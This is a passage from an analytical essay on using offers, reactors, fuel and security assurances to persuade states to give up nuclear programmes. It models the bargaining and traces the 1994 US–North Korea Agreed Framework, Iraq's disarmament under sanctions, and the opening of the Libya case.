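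If the signal works, it can matter more than the benefit. Suppose a coercer with unlimited aims always attacks after the target complies, and one with limited aims never does. The target's 0.6 chance of attack is then its estimate of the chance that the coercer has unlimited aims. If only a coercer with limited aims would make the offer, this chance falls to zero, and the harm avoided by complying rises from 20 to 80. Even an imperfect signal could be enough to make complying worthwhile. If half of all coercers with unlimited aims would make the offer too, the chance falls to about 0.43 and the harm avoided rises to 37, which exceeds the value of the programme before counting the benefit.

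The weak point in this reasoning is the assumption that being believed is worth the same to both coercers. A government planning an overthrow may gain more from disarming its target, because that makes an invasion safer. If being believed is worth 50 to it, it will give up the 40 and still gain overall, and the target again learns nothing from the offer. Signalling is therefore least reliable when the weapons programme is the main thing deterring an invasion, which is also when the target most needs reassurance.

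Some of the promises Knopf distinguishes avoid this problem because they do not depend on what the target thinks of the coercer's intentions. A security guarantee is an inducement as well as a promise, since it gives the recipient new protection. If a third state guarantees to defend the target, even a coercer with unlimited aims becomes less likely to attack, because it has to expect a larger war. But the target must believe the guarantor, and few states would want to risk war with a great power for a government just caught building a bomb.

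*Nuclear Bargaining* (Reardon 2010), a doctoral dissertation on offers and threats against nuclear programmes, gives another reason why an offer may affect how the target sees the coercer. Drawing on Oye, Reardon defines extortion as a demand backed by a threat that the coercer would otherwise have no wish to carry out. A state that suspects extortion may refuse, even when refusing would do it serious harm, to protect its reputation, as in Sechser's argument. Adversaries usually suspect extortion when they receive a threat, because they cannot tell whether the other side would prefer to carry it out, but they seldom suspect it when they are offered something new.

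Reardon notes one common exception. Governments often treat talks as a reward that the adversary must earn, and the adversary treats their refusal to talk as extortion. A coercer that offers only negotiations may therefore think it has made a concession, while the target sees the offer as another form of pressure.

### Payments that last as long as the restraint

An offer can also be a continuing exchange, in which the target keeps its programme frozen and the coercer keeps delivering what it offered. Each side can stop its part if the other breaks its promise, so the deal can survive even if neither trusts the other's intentions.

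Suppose the target's restraint is worth *w* a year to the coercer, and the payments cost it *s* a year. If the coercer keeps paying, it gains *w* − *s* every year. If it stops, it enjoys one more year of restraint for free, after which the target restarts the programme and the coercer gains nothing. Its choice depends on its *discount factor*, *d*, which is the weight it gives to next year's gains compared with this year's. With a discount factor of 0.9, a gain of 10 next year is worth 9 now. Paying indefinitely is worth (*w* − *s*) / (1 − *d*) in total, and stopping is worth *w*. The coercer therefore does at least as well by paying if

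*d* ≥ *s* / *w*.

If restraint is worth 10 a year and the payments cost 4, the coercer keeps paying when its discount factor is at least 0.4. If the payments cost 8, its discount factor has to be at least 0.8. Elections can make a government less likely to keep paying. If its discount factor is 0.9 but it sees only an even chance that its successor will keep the deal, it behaves as though its discount factor were 0.45. It would then keep making payments that cost 4, but not payments that cost 8.

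Now suppose the target has destroyed its plant and can never rebuild it. The coercer gains *w* every year whether it pays or not, so if it stops paying, it saves *s* every year and loses nothing. This bargain gives it no reason to keep paying, however patient it is. A target that foresees this will value the offer only for what it receives before the plant is gone.

Most programmes fall between these extremes, because a state that dismantles a plant still has its scientists and can eventually rebuild. If rebuilding takes *n* years, a coercer that stops paying still gets *n* years of restraint, so it keeps paying only if *d* to the power *n* ≥ *s*/*w*. With a discount factor (*d*) of 0.9 and payments (*s*) of 4 for restraint worth 10 (*w*), the coercer keeps paying if the target could rebuild within eight years, but stops if rebuilding would take nine.

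Coercers have good reasons to want rebuilding to take as long as possible. If the target can restart its plant, it can also cheat, and the coercer may provide benefits for years and still face a bomb. But the longer rebuilding takes, the less the coercer loses by breaking its promise, so irreversible dismantlement removes the target's means of enforcing the deal. If the target must dismantle first and receive the benefits later, it has to rely entirely on the coercer's good faith, even though it needed an offer because it doubted that good faith.

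The same capability also makes the target hard to trust. In *Proliferation Persuasion*, a study of states that bargain with their nuclear technology, Volpe (2015) argues that the more a state threatens to build a bomb, the harder it is to convince others that it will hold back if they meet its demands. For a deal to last, the target must therefore keep enough of its programme that the coercer fears a restart, but not so much that the coercer expects one even if it honours the deal. There may be no level of capability that satisfies both sides.

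A target that keeps its engineers can still lose its leverage if the coercer is militarily strong enough to prevent it from rebuilding. A coercer that could easily bomb a half-finished plant every few years might prefer to do that instead of making an offer.

Signalling limited aims and sustaining a continuing exchange also require opposite kinds of benefit. In an exchange, the coercer needs to be able to stop deliveries, such as monthly fuel shipments, if the target restarts its programme. Reardon counts the ability to withdraw inducements as one of their advantages. But an offer that is easy to withdraw is a poor signal of limited aims, which calls for something the coercer cannot take back. A coercer could begin with one irrevocable step and then make regular deliveries, although it could not recover what it gave in that first step if the target cheated.

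Breaking the deal into small steps limits what either side can lose at once, but in the last step the target must still give up its remaining ability to restart the programme. A government that expects the payments to stop after that has reason to delay it, so such exchanges should produce freezes more readily than full dismantlement. Full dismantlement is still possible, as Libya showed when it gave up its programme in 2003. A coercer may also keep paying after the last step because it wants other states to trust its promises, as respondents in the survey experiment did when China had kept its earlier agreement.

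### The evidence that offers work

Jakobsen, whose count of Western attempts found few lasting successes, has also argued that coercion, inducements and confidence-building should be judged in combination, not as rival explanations for success. In the terms used here, coercion makes defiance more dangerous, and an inducement compensates the target for complying. Confidence-building, in which each side tests the other with small reciprocal steps, can make the target less afraid of attack and more confident that it will receive what it was promised. Because these roles differ, a coercer could plausibly need all three, but a success in which all three were present cannot show that each was necessary.

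*Positive Inducements in International Statecraft*, a review of case studies and other empirical research, concludes that incentives work better than sanctions, and that the two together work better than either alone. Reardon agrees that incentives work better than sanctions, but largely disagrees that combining them works better when the target is an adversary. He thinks threats against adversaries usually fail and may provoke escalation.

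He tested his argument on American efforts to stop the nuclear programmes of North Korea, South Korea and Libya. The United States used both threats and offers several times in each case, so he could compare different policies towards the same government as well as outcomes across the three countries. He also used process tracing, following the chain of decisions to see whether an offer changed a government's policy in the way his theory predicted. His sources included declassified documents, memoirs and journalists' interviews with participants.

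Reardon found that inducements succeeded at least once in each of the three cases, including one agreement with North Korea that later collapsed. Threats and sanctions succeeded only against South Korea, an American ally, and did not settle the matter permanently. He says this is partly because allies depend on each other for things they can withhold, while adversaries have often already protected themselves against each other's pressure.

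Reardon explains the success of offers through politics inside the target state. Officials there often disagree about whether the programme is worthwhile, and an offer can strengthen those who would rather have trade and better relations. By giving them more influence over the decision, it can lower the value that the government places on its programme. The inequality leaves this out because it treats the target as a single decision-maker. An offer will do little if the leader is committed to the bomb and can ignore everyone else, and Reardon accepts that timing and luck mattered a great deal in his cases.

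Reardon's comparison depends heavily on what counts as an offer. He judges the UN sanctions on Libya unsuccessful as threats, but accepts that they gave the states negotiating with Libya leverage and became the basis for later inducements. On Baldwin's account, this is a coercer imposing a harm and then offering to end it. A reader could equally count it as a success for pressure and offers together. Reardon replies that the inducements could have been offered without the sanctions, and that some, such as accepting the regime's legitimacy, did not depend on them. That is possible, but nobody could have offered to lift sanctions that had never been imposed.

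Dorussen (2001), in *Mixing Carrots with Sticks*, had already identified this weakness in a review of earlier books on incentives. He argued that researchers must carefully distinguish incentives from sanctions, and that none of the books had derived the conditions under which incentives should matter more. He also criticised the selection bias in the books' case studies. Reardon does better on theory, since he explains why adversaries should respond differently from allies. But inducements succeeded at least once in every case he chose, so his results can show how an offer may work but not how often offers fail. He calls the study a "plausibility probe", meant to establish whether the theory deserves a wider test.

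### Do offers reward proliferators?

Many officials object to offers on principle, because rewarding a state for no longer breaking the rules may encourage others to break them. Baldwin thought that a reputation for buying off opponents gives people a reason to become opponents, and he observed that blackmailers target rich people rather than poor ones.

Volpe shows that the concern has a historical basis. He identifies seven states that used their ability to make bomb material to back up demands: Italy, West Germany, Japan, Pakistan, North Korea, Libya and Iran. Japan, for example, subtly linked its nuclear future to the return of Okinawa, then under US control. In 1975 the Central Intelligence Agency predicted that such behaviour would become more common. Volpe thinks Libya and Iran, however, were mainly trying to escape the danger and pressure their programmes had brought on them, rather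 than to blackmail others.

He also finds limits to what a state can gain this way. A state that cannot yet enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium has little to threaten with, and others may stop its programme first. A state close to a bomb can make a frightening threat but struggles to make a credible promise of restraint. Volpe therefore places the best bargaining position at the point when a state first acquires the technology, after which further progress brings diminishing returns. In his later book on the subject, *Leveraging Latency* (2023), he notes that many states tried to bargain this way and failed. So the prospect of an offer gives a government little reason to keep expanding its programme, but may still give it a reason to build its first enrichment plant.

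Whether that reason is strong enough depends on how the state would fare after selling. In the example with the doubtful assurance, a target that accepts the offer expects to lose 60 from a possible attack and gain 18 from the benefit. This leaves it 42 worse off than a state that never started a programme and never faced the threat, so no government would start one to get the offer. With the believable assurance, the expected loss is only 10, so the same offer would leave the target 8 better off, before subtracting the cost of the programme. But that target would have complied without any offer. A coercer can avoid rewarding programmes in this way by not making offers to targets that already have enough reason to comply.

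The risk that an offer will encourage other governments to start programmes is harder to avoid when the offer is what makes the assurance believable. The target then gets both safety and the benefit, and other governments may notice only the benefit. They still have reason not to copy the target, because starting a programme risks sanctions, isolation and a preventive attack. Volpe argues that for this reason states rarely acquire the technology simply to have something to trade.

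A coercer can further reduce the reward for breaking the rules by offering what law-abiding states already have, such as normal trade and diplomatic relations. The target is then better off than it is now, but no better off than a state that never broke the rules. Free reactors are harder to defend on these grounds, because other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty pay for theirs.

The same target may also try to sell its restraint twice. In the continuing exchange, the coercer valued restraint at 10 a year and paid 4 for it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the coercer would pay up to 9 to stop the programme restarting, and a target that realised this could demand more than twice the original price. Dismantling the plant would protect the coercer from such a demand but would also leave the target unable to respond if the payments stopped.

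Volpe recommends that the United States combine rewards with punishments where this prevents further progress towards a bomb, and that it keep delivering the benefits for as long as the agreement lasts, so that the other side has no excuse to cheat. Critics of rewarding proliferators could object that this commits the coercer to providing benefits indefinitely. But if the target believes the threat and doubts the assurance, a coercer with nothing to offer must make the assurance believable by other means, use force, or accept the programme.

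## Civilian reactors for North Korea: the Agreed Framework, 1994 to 2003

In October 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for two nuclear power reactors, fuel oil and steps towards normal relations with the United States. The deal, called the Agreed Framework, lasted eight years. It followed a crisis in which the Pentagon drew up plans to bomb North Korea's main nuclear site. The deal was a continuing exchange, because North Korea kept its plants and could restart them if the benefits stopped.

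### The inspection dispute

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not ratify its inspection agreement until April 1992, nearly five years late. At Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang, it had a working reactor with an electrical output of 5 megawatts, a 50-megawatt reactor under construction and a partly built reprocessing plant. It was also building a 200-megawatt reactor at Taechon. All three reactors were graphite-moderated, a design well suited to producing plutonium.

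Sigal's *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis* describes how a small discrepancy grew into a confrontation. North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in 1990. But samples that inspectors took in July 1992 pointed to reprocessing on three occasions between 1989 and 1991, and American analysts thought North Korea might have hidden enough plutonium for one or two bombs. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March it gave ninety days' notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended the withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. By then the United States had agreed to talks and to a joint statement that included assurances against the threat and use of force.

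American officials worried about the plutonium North Korea could still produce as well as what it might already have. The fuel inside the 5-megawatt reactor contained enough for five or six bombs, and Sigal reports that the plants under construction could have supplied enough for up to 30 more a year. By late 1993 Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, thought it made no sense to chase a few missing kilograms while North Korea accumulated hundreds. The IAEA disagreed, because it had missed Iraq's bomb programme and feared that leniency would set a precedent.

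South Korea's demands helped to wreck a deal for four steps to happen simultaneously on 1 March 1994. Under the agreed text, the two Koreas would resume contacts about exchanging envoys. But South Korea, with Washington's backing, insisted that the exchange itself take place before it would call off Team Spirit, its large annual military exercise with the United States. North Korea then stopped IAEA inspectors from taking some of their samples, and the agency withdrew the inspectors. In *Lessons From The Agreed Framework*, Wit, Poneman and Gallucci (2004), three former American officials, concede that the demand for envoys had nothing to do with plutonium or American security. In Pauly's terms, an ally had entangled a nuclear demand with a political one.

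The United States and South Korea had used their Team Spirit military exercise both to reassure North Korea and to threaten it. In September 1991 the first President Bush announced that he would remove American nuclear warheads from South Korea, and the allies later suspended the exercise. Within months North Korea had signed a denuclearisation pledge with the South and a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. But in October 1992 the allies decided to revive Team Spirit to press for wider inspections. North Korea had now seen how easily they could reverse an assurance, and it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty four days after the exercise began.

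### From the unloading of the reactor to Carter's visit

In May 1994 North Korea began removing the fuel from the 5-megawatt reactor. Inspectors wanted to set aside selected rods to help them reconstruct the reactor's history, and Gallucci had warned that Washington would end the talks if North Korea removed the fuel without letting them do so. North Korea went ahead anyway. The CIA expected the work to take three months, but by early June the IAEA reported that it had lost its chance to select the rods. Inspectors could still watch the fuel going into cooling ponds, so they would have noticed an attempt to take it for bombs.

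The Pentagon prepared to destroy the Yongbyon plant with cruise missiles and F-117 stealth aircraft. William Perry, the defence secretary, had drawn up the plan and believed it would work without spreading radiation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former Defense Secretary William Perry on why we didn’t go to war* (2017). He decided against it because he expected North Korea to retaliate against the South and start a much larger war. South Korea's defence minister had told him in April that another war would leave the country "totally wiped out", according to records published by the National Security Archive (2014). American intelligence agencies also thought it more likely than not that North Korea already had one or two bombs, Gallucci recalls in the Washington Examiner's *History lesson*.

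The administration turned to economic sanctions instead. China opposed them in the Security Council, and North Korea said it would treat them as an act of war. On 16 June President Bill Clinton was meeting his advisers about sending reinforcements to South Korea when Jimmy Carter, the former president, telephoned from Pyongyang, where he had gone without official endorsement. Kim Il Sung, North Korea's leader, had promised Carter to freeze the programme and let the inspectors stay. Clinton suspended the sanctions threat on 22 June, a decision the Heritage Foundation criticised at the time in *Fixing Jimmy Carter's Mistakes*.

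### What the threat and the offer each contributed

Wit and colleagues think the settlement needed both threats and offers. They think North Korea would have taken an offer without threats as a sign that the United States was desperate, while threats alone would have given it no reason to comply except to avoid pain. They believe that the military build-up and the sanctions drive pushed Kim to back down, and that Carter gave him a way to do so without humiliation. Sigal disagrees, arguing that the United States tried coercion for nearly three years without success, then succeeded within four months once it negotiated seriously.

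There is good evidence for Sigal's view. North Korea asked for light-water reactors in May and June 1992 and offered to abandon reprocessing in return, but the first Bush administration never replied. North Korea could have unloaded its reactor at any time from 1992, but it held off until 1994, when it unloaded the fuel despite American warnings. In July 1993 the Clinton administration said it was prepared to support the supply of reactors, but it kept attaching conditions to further talks, so North Korea still had no firm offer it could accept when it unloaded the fuel.

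But Kim made his promise when the pressure was at its peak, and he had little reason to think the Americans were bluffing. Former officials were publicly urging an ultimatum backed by bombing. Perry later said of the American refusal to accept a North Korean bomb, "then we really meant it" (The Philippine Star, 2017). Wit and colleagues report signs that China might not protect North Korea from sanctions, although Sigal describes China as still openly opposing sanctions. Without North Korean records, we can't tell how Kim judged the danger.

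The crisis also frightened Washington, where the prospect of a second Korean war made a bargain over future plutonium look much better, even if it left the question of past plutonium open. The threat and the American offer both changed within a few weeks, so the timing of Kim's concession cannot show which mattered more. But the threat more plausibly explains why he conceded in June than why he was interested in reactors two years earlier.

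Much also depended on what North Korea wanted the programme for. Elliott (1994), in *Will Economic Sanctions Work Against North Korea?*, pointed out that sanctions were unlikely to make North Korea's leader give up the bomb if he thought his regime's survival depended on it, but that a mixture of threats and offers might work if he saw it as a bargaining chip. Volpe, in an article for the Carnegie Endowment (2017), argues that North Korea in 1994 was near the point at which a state bargains best, when it would still give up relatively little by freezing its programme.

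### The October 1994 text

The first part of the Agreed Framework ("The World and Japan" Database, 1994) committed the United States to arrange for light-water reactors with a total capacity of about 2,000 megawatts by a target date of 2003. This was nearly eight times the combined capacity of North Korea's three graphite reactors, of which only the smallest worked. Until the first new reactor was ready, the United States would also arrange deliveries of heavy fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year. North Korea would freeze its graphite reactors and reprocessing plant and eventually dismantle them. It would store the fuel it had unloaded and not reprocess it.

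In the second part, the two governments promised to reduce barriers to trade and investment within three months, open liaison offices in each other's capitals and eventually exchange ambassadors. In the third part, the United States promised to give North Korea formal assurances against the threat or use of American nuclear weapons. North Korea promised to resume talks with the South and carry out the two Koreas' 1991 denuclearisation declaration, which banned reprocessing and enrichment. In the fourth part, North Korea agreed to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and, later, to accept full inspections.

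| Stage | The United States and its partners | North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Within one month | Have already given a written promise of reactors and oil | Freezes its plants and admits IAEA monitors |
| Within three months | Begin oil deliveries and reduce trade barriers | Reduces its own trade barriers and maintains the freeze |
| When both sides sign a reactor supply contract, which the United States aims to secure within six months | Begin work on the reactors | Allows ordinary inspections of plants outside the freeze |
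| When much of the reactor project is complete | Hold back the key nuclear components | Satisfies the IAEA about its past plutonium |
| When the reactor project is complete | Have delivered both reactors | Finishes dismantling its graphite reactors and related plants |

This order protected both sides. North Korea did not have to dismantle anything until it could see the new reactors being built, and the United States could hold back their nuclear components until inspectors had resolved the question of North Korea's past plutonium production. Even after the reactors were finished, foreign suppliers could withhold the fuel. But the hardest concessions were all years away, and each depended on an expensive construction project.

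The formal assurance in the Agreed Framework covered only nuclear weapons, although the Pentagon had planned to attack Yongbyon with conventional ones. The two governments included a broader promise only indirectly, by reaffirming in the preamble the principles of their June 1993 statement, which covered all force.

The promise of reactors was also weaker than it looked. In *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances*, Clinton (1994) pledged to use "the full powers of my office" to arrange them. If the project failed through no fault of North Korea, he would try to have the United States provide the reactors, if Congress approved. In 1996 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, described the deal as a political agreement whose pledges were not legally enforceable. Clinton had avoided a ratification vote, but he still had to ask Congress for money every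 year.

### How the benefits arrived

The Pentagon used emergency funds to buy the first 50,000 tons of oil, which reached North Korea in January 1995. In March the United States, South Korea and Japan founded the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) to build the reactors and supply the rest of the oil. The General Accounting Office's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999) gives the quantities and costs. From 1996, each year's deliveries were due by late October.

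| Delivery year | Metric tons | Cost | Last delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 150,393 | $15.8 million | October 1995 |
| 1996 | 500,000 | $67.4 million | October 1996 |
| 1997 | 500,327 | $65.0 million | January 1998 |
| 1998 | 499,910 | $48.7 million | February 1999 |

KEDO delivered almost exactly the promised quantity of oil, though often late. In some months it sent nothing, and in October 1996 it sent more than a fifth of the annual total, which North Korea's ports could not easily unload. KEDO depended on contributions that legislatures had to approve, and by May 1997 it owed about $46 million to banks and oil suppliers. North Korea repeatedly asked for a firm timetable, but in February 1999 it received a provisional one, with a warning that deliveries depended on funding. American officials saw some evidence that North Korea had put perhaps 5% of the oil to unauthorised uses.

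Republicans, many of whom disliked the deal, won control of Congress less than three weeks after it was signed. In August 1998 North Korea fired a missile over Japan, which led to calls in Washington and Tokyo to abandon the agreement. Congress threatened to refuse that year's money but then granted the full $35 million with conditions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Congress Okays KEDO Funding; Japan Lifts LWR Funding Block*. Japan also restored its suspended support for the reactors. By January 2002 the annual cost of the oil had risen to more than $100 million (Congressional Research Service, 2002).

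The reactors fell much further behind. KEDO and North Korea signed the supply contract in December 1995, about eight months after the target date. South Korea and Japan had agreed to pay most of the estimated $4 billion, but the General Accounting Office (1997) found that by April 1997 they had contributed only about $38 million to KEDO. Of this, $9 million was for surveys and other preparation, and half was collateral for oil loans. North Korea caused some of the delay, for example when one of its submarines ran aground in South Korea during a 1996 spying mission. Work at the site began in 1997, but KEDO did not pour the first concrete for a reactor building until August 2002, five months before 2003, the target year.

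Sanctions relief was slow too. In 1995 the United States eased a few restrictions, such as those on telephone links, but it did not lift most of its trade ban until June 2000. In a 1998 briefing paper described by the National Security Archive, the State Department treated further easing as a reward for progress on the Framework and on other security issues. This raised the baseline problem again, because North Korea could argue that Washington had already promised to reduce trade barriers within three months and now wanted something more in return for the same concession.

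After the 1998 missile test, Perry reviewed American policy at Clinton's request. He and his adviser Ashton Carter write in The New York Times' *The Crisis Last Time* that they rejected both undermining the regime and buying its compliance with new economic rewards. In May 1999 they told officials in Pyongyang that the United States would affirm its lack of hostile intent if North Korea verifiably gave up its nuclear and missile programmes. They said that otherwise the allies would use every form of pressure, including some that risked war. North Korea then suspended long-range missile tests and let American inspectors visit a mountain where they suspected it was hiding nuclear work. These steps were useful, but they did not bring the central bargain of reactors for dismantlement closer to completion.

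### The collapse of 2002–03

George W. Bush became president in January 2001, and a year later he called North Korea part of an "axis of evil" with Iran and Iraq. In October 2002 James Kelly, an assistant secretary of state, confronted North Korean officials with American evidence of a secret enrichment programme. The Americans understood the officials to confirm that the programme existed, but North Korea later denied that they had. In November KEDO's board decided to stop oil deliveries starting in December.

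By the end of December, North Korea had announced that it would restart Yongbyon and had expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Bush administration officials admitted that the intensity of the response had surprised them, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). It should not have surprised them, because the deal left North Korea no way to enforce it except by restarting Yongbyon. North Korea cited the end of the oil shipments as a justification.

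The American threat was much weaker this time. Joseph, in *Strategic Mistake*, contrasts Clinton's readiness to bomb in 1994 with Bush's failure to act when North Korea removed the spent fuel from storage. Bush's officials thought the enrichment programme proved that North Korea had never intended to disarm, so they saw no point in preserving a compromise. Joseph objects that they responded to a small and distant danger by giving up control of a large and immediate one, since the spent fuel could yield bombs within months and the enrichment programme was still years from doing so.

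The reactor project lasted longer than the rest of the agreement. By its own account, KEDO suspended construction in December 2003, withdrew its last workers in January 2006 and ended the project that May.

### Why the agreement failed

*North Korean cheating* is the most direct explanation. Enrichment broke the 1991 declaration, which the Framework obliged North Korea to carry out, though the freeze itself covered only the plutonium plants. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a working enrichment plant, which proved that it had eventually built one but not how far it had got by 2002. The programme seems to have begun before George W. Bush took office, so his hostility cannot have caused it. But cheating does not explain the timing of the end of the plutonium freeze, because North Korea kept the freeze while it worked on enrichment and ended it only after KEDO stopped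 the oil shipments.

Others blame *American failure to deliver*, especially the slow progress on the reactors, as Pauly notes. But delay alone does not seem to explain the collapse, because North Korea did not restart Yongbyon in the late 1990s, when the oil was months late and the reactors were years behind. Delay probably contributed indirectly, by giving North Korea good reason to doubt that the reactors would ever arrive and so to prepare an alternative.

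That is close to the third explanation, in which *each side hedged against the other*. South Korea, Japan and the United States were reluctant to spend billions on a government that might cheat or collapse, and North Korea was reluctant to rely on governments that might never pay. Each side's precautions then confirmed the other's suspicions. I put more weight on this explanation than on the other two because it accounts for both the long freeze and the secret work. Its weakness is that it fits almost any mixture of cooperation and betrayal. A government that wanted insurance and one that had always planned to cheat would both have hidden an enrichment programme. Outsiders could have told them apart only when the reactors neared completion and North Korea had to open its records and dismantle its plants, but the deal never reached that point.

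### What the freeze prevented

The most certain gain was that the fuel unloaded in 1994 stayed in storage under inspection until the end of 2002. Sigal estimated that it contained enough plutonium for five or six bombs, Perry and Ashton Carter said about five, and Joseph said four or five.

It is harder to estimate how much more North Korea would have produced without the freeze. In February 1994 the Heritage Foundation's *North Korea's Nuclear Threat Challenges the World and Tests America's Resolve* estimated that the 50-megawatt reactor could supply about six bombs a year. If output rose in proportion to power, the 200-megawatt reactor would have supplied 24, and the two together would match Sigal's figure of up to 30. On the same assumption, the small reactor would have added about five bombs over the eight years of the freeze. So even without the larger reactors, North Korea might have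 had material for about ten more bombs by 2002. Running the 50-megawatt reactor from 1997 to 2002 would have added another 36.

The larger numbers rest on the assumption that a country in economic collapse could have finished and run the reactors on schedule, which is doubtful. But the freeze had a lasting effect on those reactors. North Korea announced in 2002 that it would resume construction, but it never completed either one. The smaller reactor and the stored fuel were still enough to restart the weapons programme. North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006, and Joseph cites reports that it quadrupled its plutonium stockpile between 2002 and 2007.

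### Later offers

In September 2005 North Korea promised in six-country talks to abandon its nuclear weapons and programmes. The other governments offered energy aid and agreed to discuss a light-water reactor "at an appropriate time". North Korea wanted the reactor before it disarmed, while the United States wanted disarmament first. That same month the US Treasury accused a bank in Macau of laundering money for North Korea, which soon lost access to its accounts there. In February 2007 North Korea again agreed to a freeze at Yongbyon in exchange for energy aid and some financial relief, but the deal broke down over verification the following year.

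On 29 February 2012 North Korea agreed to suspend nuclear tests, long-range missile launches and enrichment at Yongbyon, and the United States agreed to provide 240,000 tons of food aid. Six weeks later North Korea launched a rocket that it said was carrying a satellite, and the United States cancelled the food aid. President Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un, Kim Il Sung's grandson, held their first summit in June 2018. Trump promised security guarantees, and Kim committed to work towards denuclearisation. In Hanoi the following February, Kim offered to dismantle Yongbyon in return for relief from the most damaging UN sanctions. Trump wanted him to give up more, and they parted without a deal.

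Volpe argues that bargains like the 1994 one became much harder to reach once North Korea had produced large quantities of plutonium and tested a bomb, because it then had far more to give up. North Korean officials also point out that Libya's government was overthrown after it disarmed. In 2022 Kim vowed never to surrender his weapons, and in September 2025 he said he would talk to the United States only if it dropped its demand for denuclearisation. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, has proposed starting with a freeze. Pauly supports this and thinks the allies should stop mentioning denuclearisation for now, because the demand interferes with deterrence.

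## Promises to leave a regime in place: Iraq, Libya and Ukraine

North Korean officials cite Libya because its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, gave up his weapons programmes in 2003 and was overthrown and killed in 2011. In 2003 the United States and Britain had told him that they wanted him to disarm and were not seeking to remove him. A threatened ruler may care more about a promise to leave him in power than about reactors or fuel oil, because he would not benefit from either if he were killed or exiled.

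A coercer can make a narrow promise not to overthrow a ruler because of the weapons he is giving up, or a broad promise not to remove him by force whatever else he does. The narrow promise is easier to keep, but the ruler also wants to survive dangers that have nothing to do with weapons.

In the earlier inequality, *C* is here the leader's loss of power and perhaps of life. When *C* is that large, the leader's decision depends mostly on whether disarming makes removal less likely. Iraq and Libya allow a rough comparison, because the United States refused to give Saddam Hussein the promise it eventually gave Gaddafi.

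### Iraq: sanctions that would outlast compliance

After the war that drove Iraq out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 687 in April 1991. It banned Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and linked the end of sanctions to disarmament. On paper, Saddam could keep his government if he gave up these weapons.

Within weeks American officials said otherwise. On 9 May Richard Haass, who handled the region on the National Security Council staff, said that "all possible sanctions will remain in place until he is gone", according to *Iraq Cannot Have Peace with Saddam Hussein in Power* (1991). Later that month MEES's *US and UK Affirm No Easing of UN Sanctions* (1991) reported that Britain took the same position. James Baker, the secretary of state, then repeated it to Congress. *Baker Says Sanctions Must Stay as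 Long* (Fletcher and Theodoulou, 1991) pointed out that he was going beyond the terms of the UN ceasefire. The United States could enforce this policy alone, because it could veto any Security Council decision to lift the sanctions.

Saddam disarmed anyway, but in a way that made his compliance almost impossible to prove. He first wanted to restart the centrifuge programme, but the threat of another war changed his mind. He then had his chemical and biological stocks destroyed in secret, along with many of the records that could have confirmed their destruction. His son-in-law Hussein Kamil advised him to declare only what the inspectors already knew about.

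Pauly reconstructs these decisions partly from Saddam's recordings of his own meetings, which American forces captured in 2003. In August 1991 Saddam complained to his advisers that he had given up everything and received "not even a piece of bread" in exchange.

Pauly rates the assurance to Iraq as highly believable in 1991, which is hard to reconcile with that complaint or with what Haass and Baker had said in May. The explanation may be that Iraq faced two punishments, war and sanctions. Resolution 687 made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire, so Saddam could believe that disarming would prevent another war even if he doubted that it would end the sanctions. He also hoped that France and Russia, which came to favour easing sanctions in stages, would persuade the rest of the Security Council to agree.

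These hopes faded over the next few years. In November 1993 Iraq accepted long-term monitoring, which it had resisted for two years, but got no sanctions relief. In October 1994 Saddam moved troops towards Kuwait, planning to trade their withdrawal for an end to sanctions, but he backed down when the United States resisted.

In August 1995 Kamil defected to Jordan and told inspectors about Iraq's biological warheads and its crash effort to build a nuclear bomb in 1990. Iraqi officials assumed their secrets were out, so they moved boxes of hidden documents to a chicken farm that Kamil owned and hinted to the inspectors that they should look there. The CIA concluded in 2004 that this was a genuine attempt to come clean while saving face. But at the time, the episode convinced Western governments that Iraq was a skilled liar with more to hide, the reaction that a target in the "cheater's dilemma"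 fears.

Saddam began telling his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, gave him more reason to think so by calling for a successor regime and rejecting the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations.

Iraq stopped cooperating with the inspectors on 5 August 1998. In October Congress passed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made Saddam's removal a declared aim of American policy. Iraq gave way in November, when the United States and Britain threatened to attack, but soon reversed itself. The inspectors left in December, just before four days of American and British air strikes.

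The Iraq Liberation Act cannot explain Iraq's decision in August, because Congress passed it two months later. But it made it harder for a president to promise Saddam that he would survive, since doing so would now have meant disowning an act of Congress. Pauly treats 1998 as a turning point. He thinks the main obstacle before then was a doubtful assurance, and that afterwards there was also a demand no ruler would accept. The American statements of May 1991 suggest a less abrupt change, because officials had been linking sanctions to Saddam's departure from the start.

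Others have argued that the sanctions were too leaky to hurt Saddam, or that he hid his disarmament so that Iran would still fear him. Pauly answers that the recordings show Saddam wanted the sanctions lifted but could not see how to achieve it. Pauly finds no new evidence for the theory about Iran.

But Pauly accepts that his own theory does not explain why Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002. An American invasion was looming, and Saddam had less reason than ever to think that letting them in would save him. He may have hoped to delay the attack or to make it harder for Washington to find allies. A target can have such reasons to comply even when it disbelieves the assurance.

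Compliance could no longer have protected Saddam Hussein. In March 2003 President George W. Bush publicly gave him 48 hours to leave Iraq, but said in private that "if Saddam Hussein leaves, we'll go in anyway". The invaders found no weapons stockpiles, because Iraq had destroyed them years before.

### Libya: from Lockerbie to the secret talks

The United States had wanted to be rid of Gaddafi too. In 1986 American aircraft bombed Libya, hitting one of his homes, after Libyan-backed terrorists attacked a Berlin nightclub popular with American soldiers. Four years later Gaddafi said that if Libya had missiles able to reach New York, the United States would no longer think about attacking. This history made the later promise not to overthrow him especially valuable. If he wanted a bomb partly to protect his rule, a believable promise would reduce both his fear of disarming and his need for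 the bomb.

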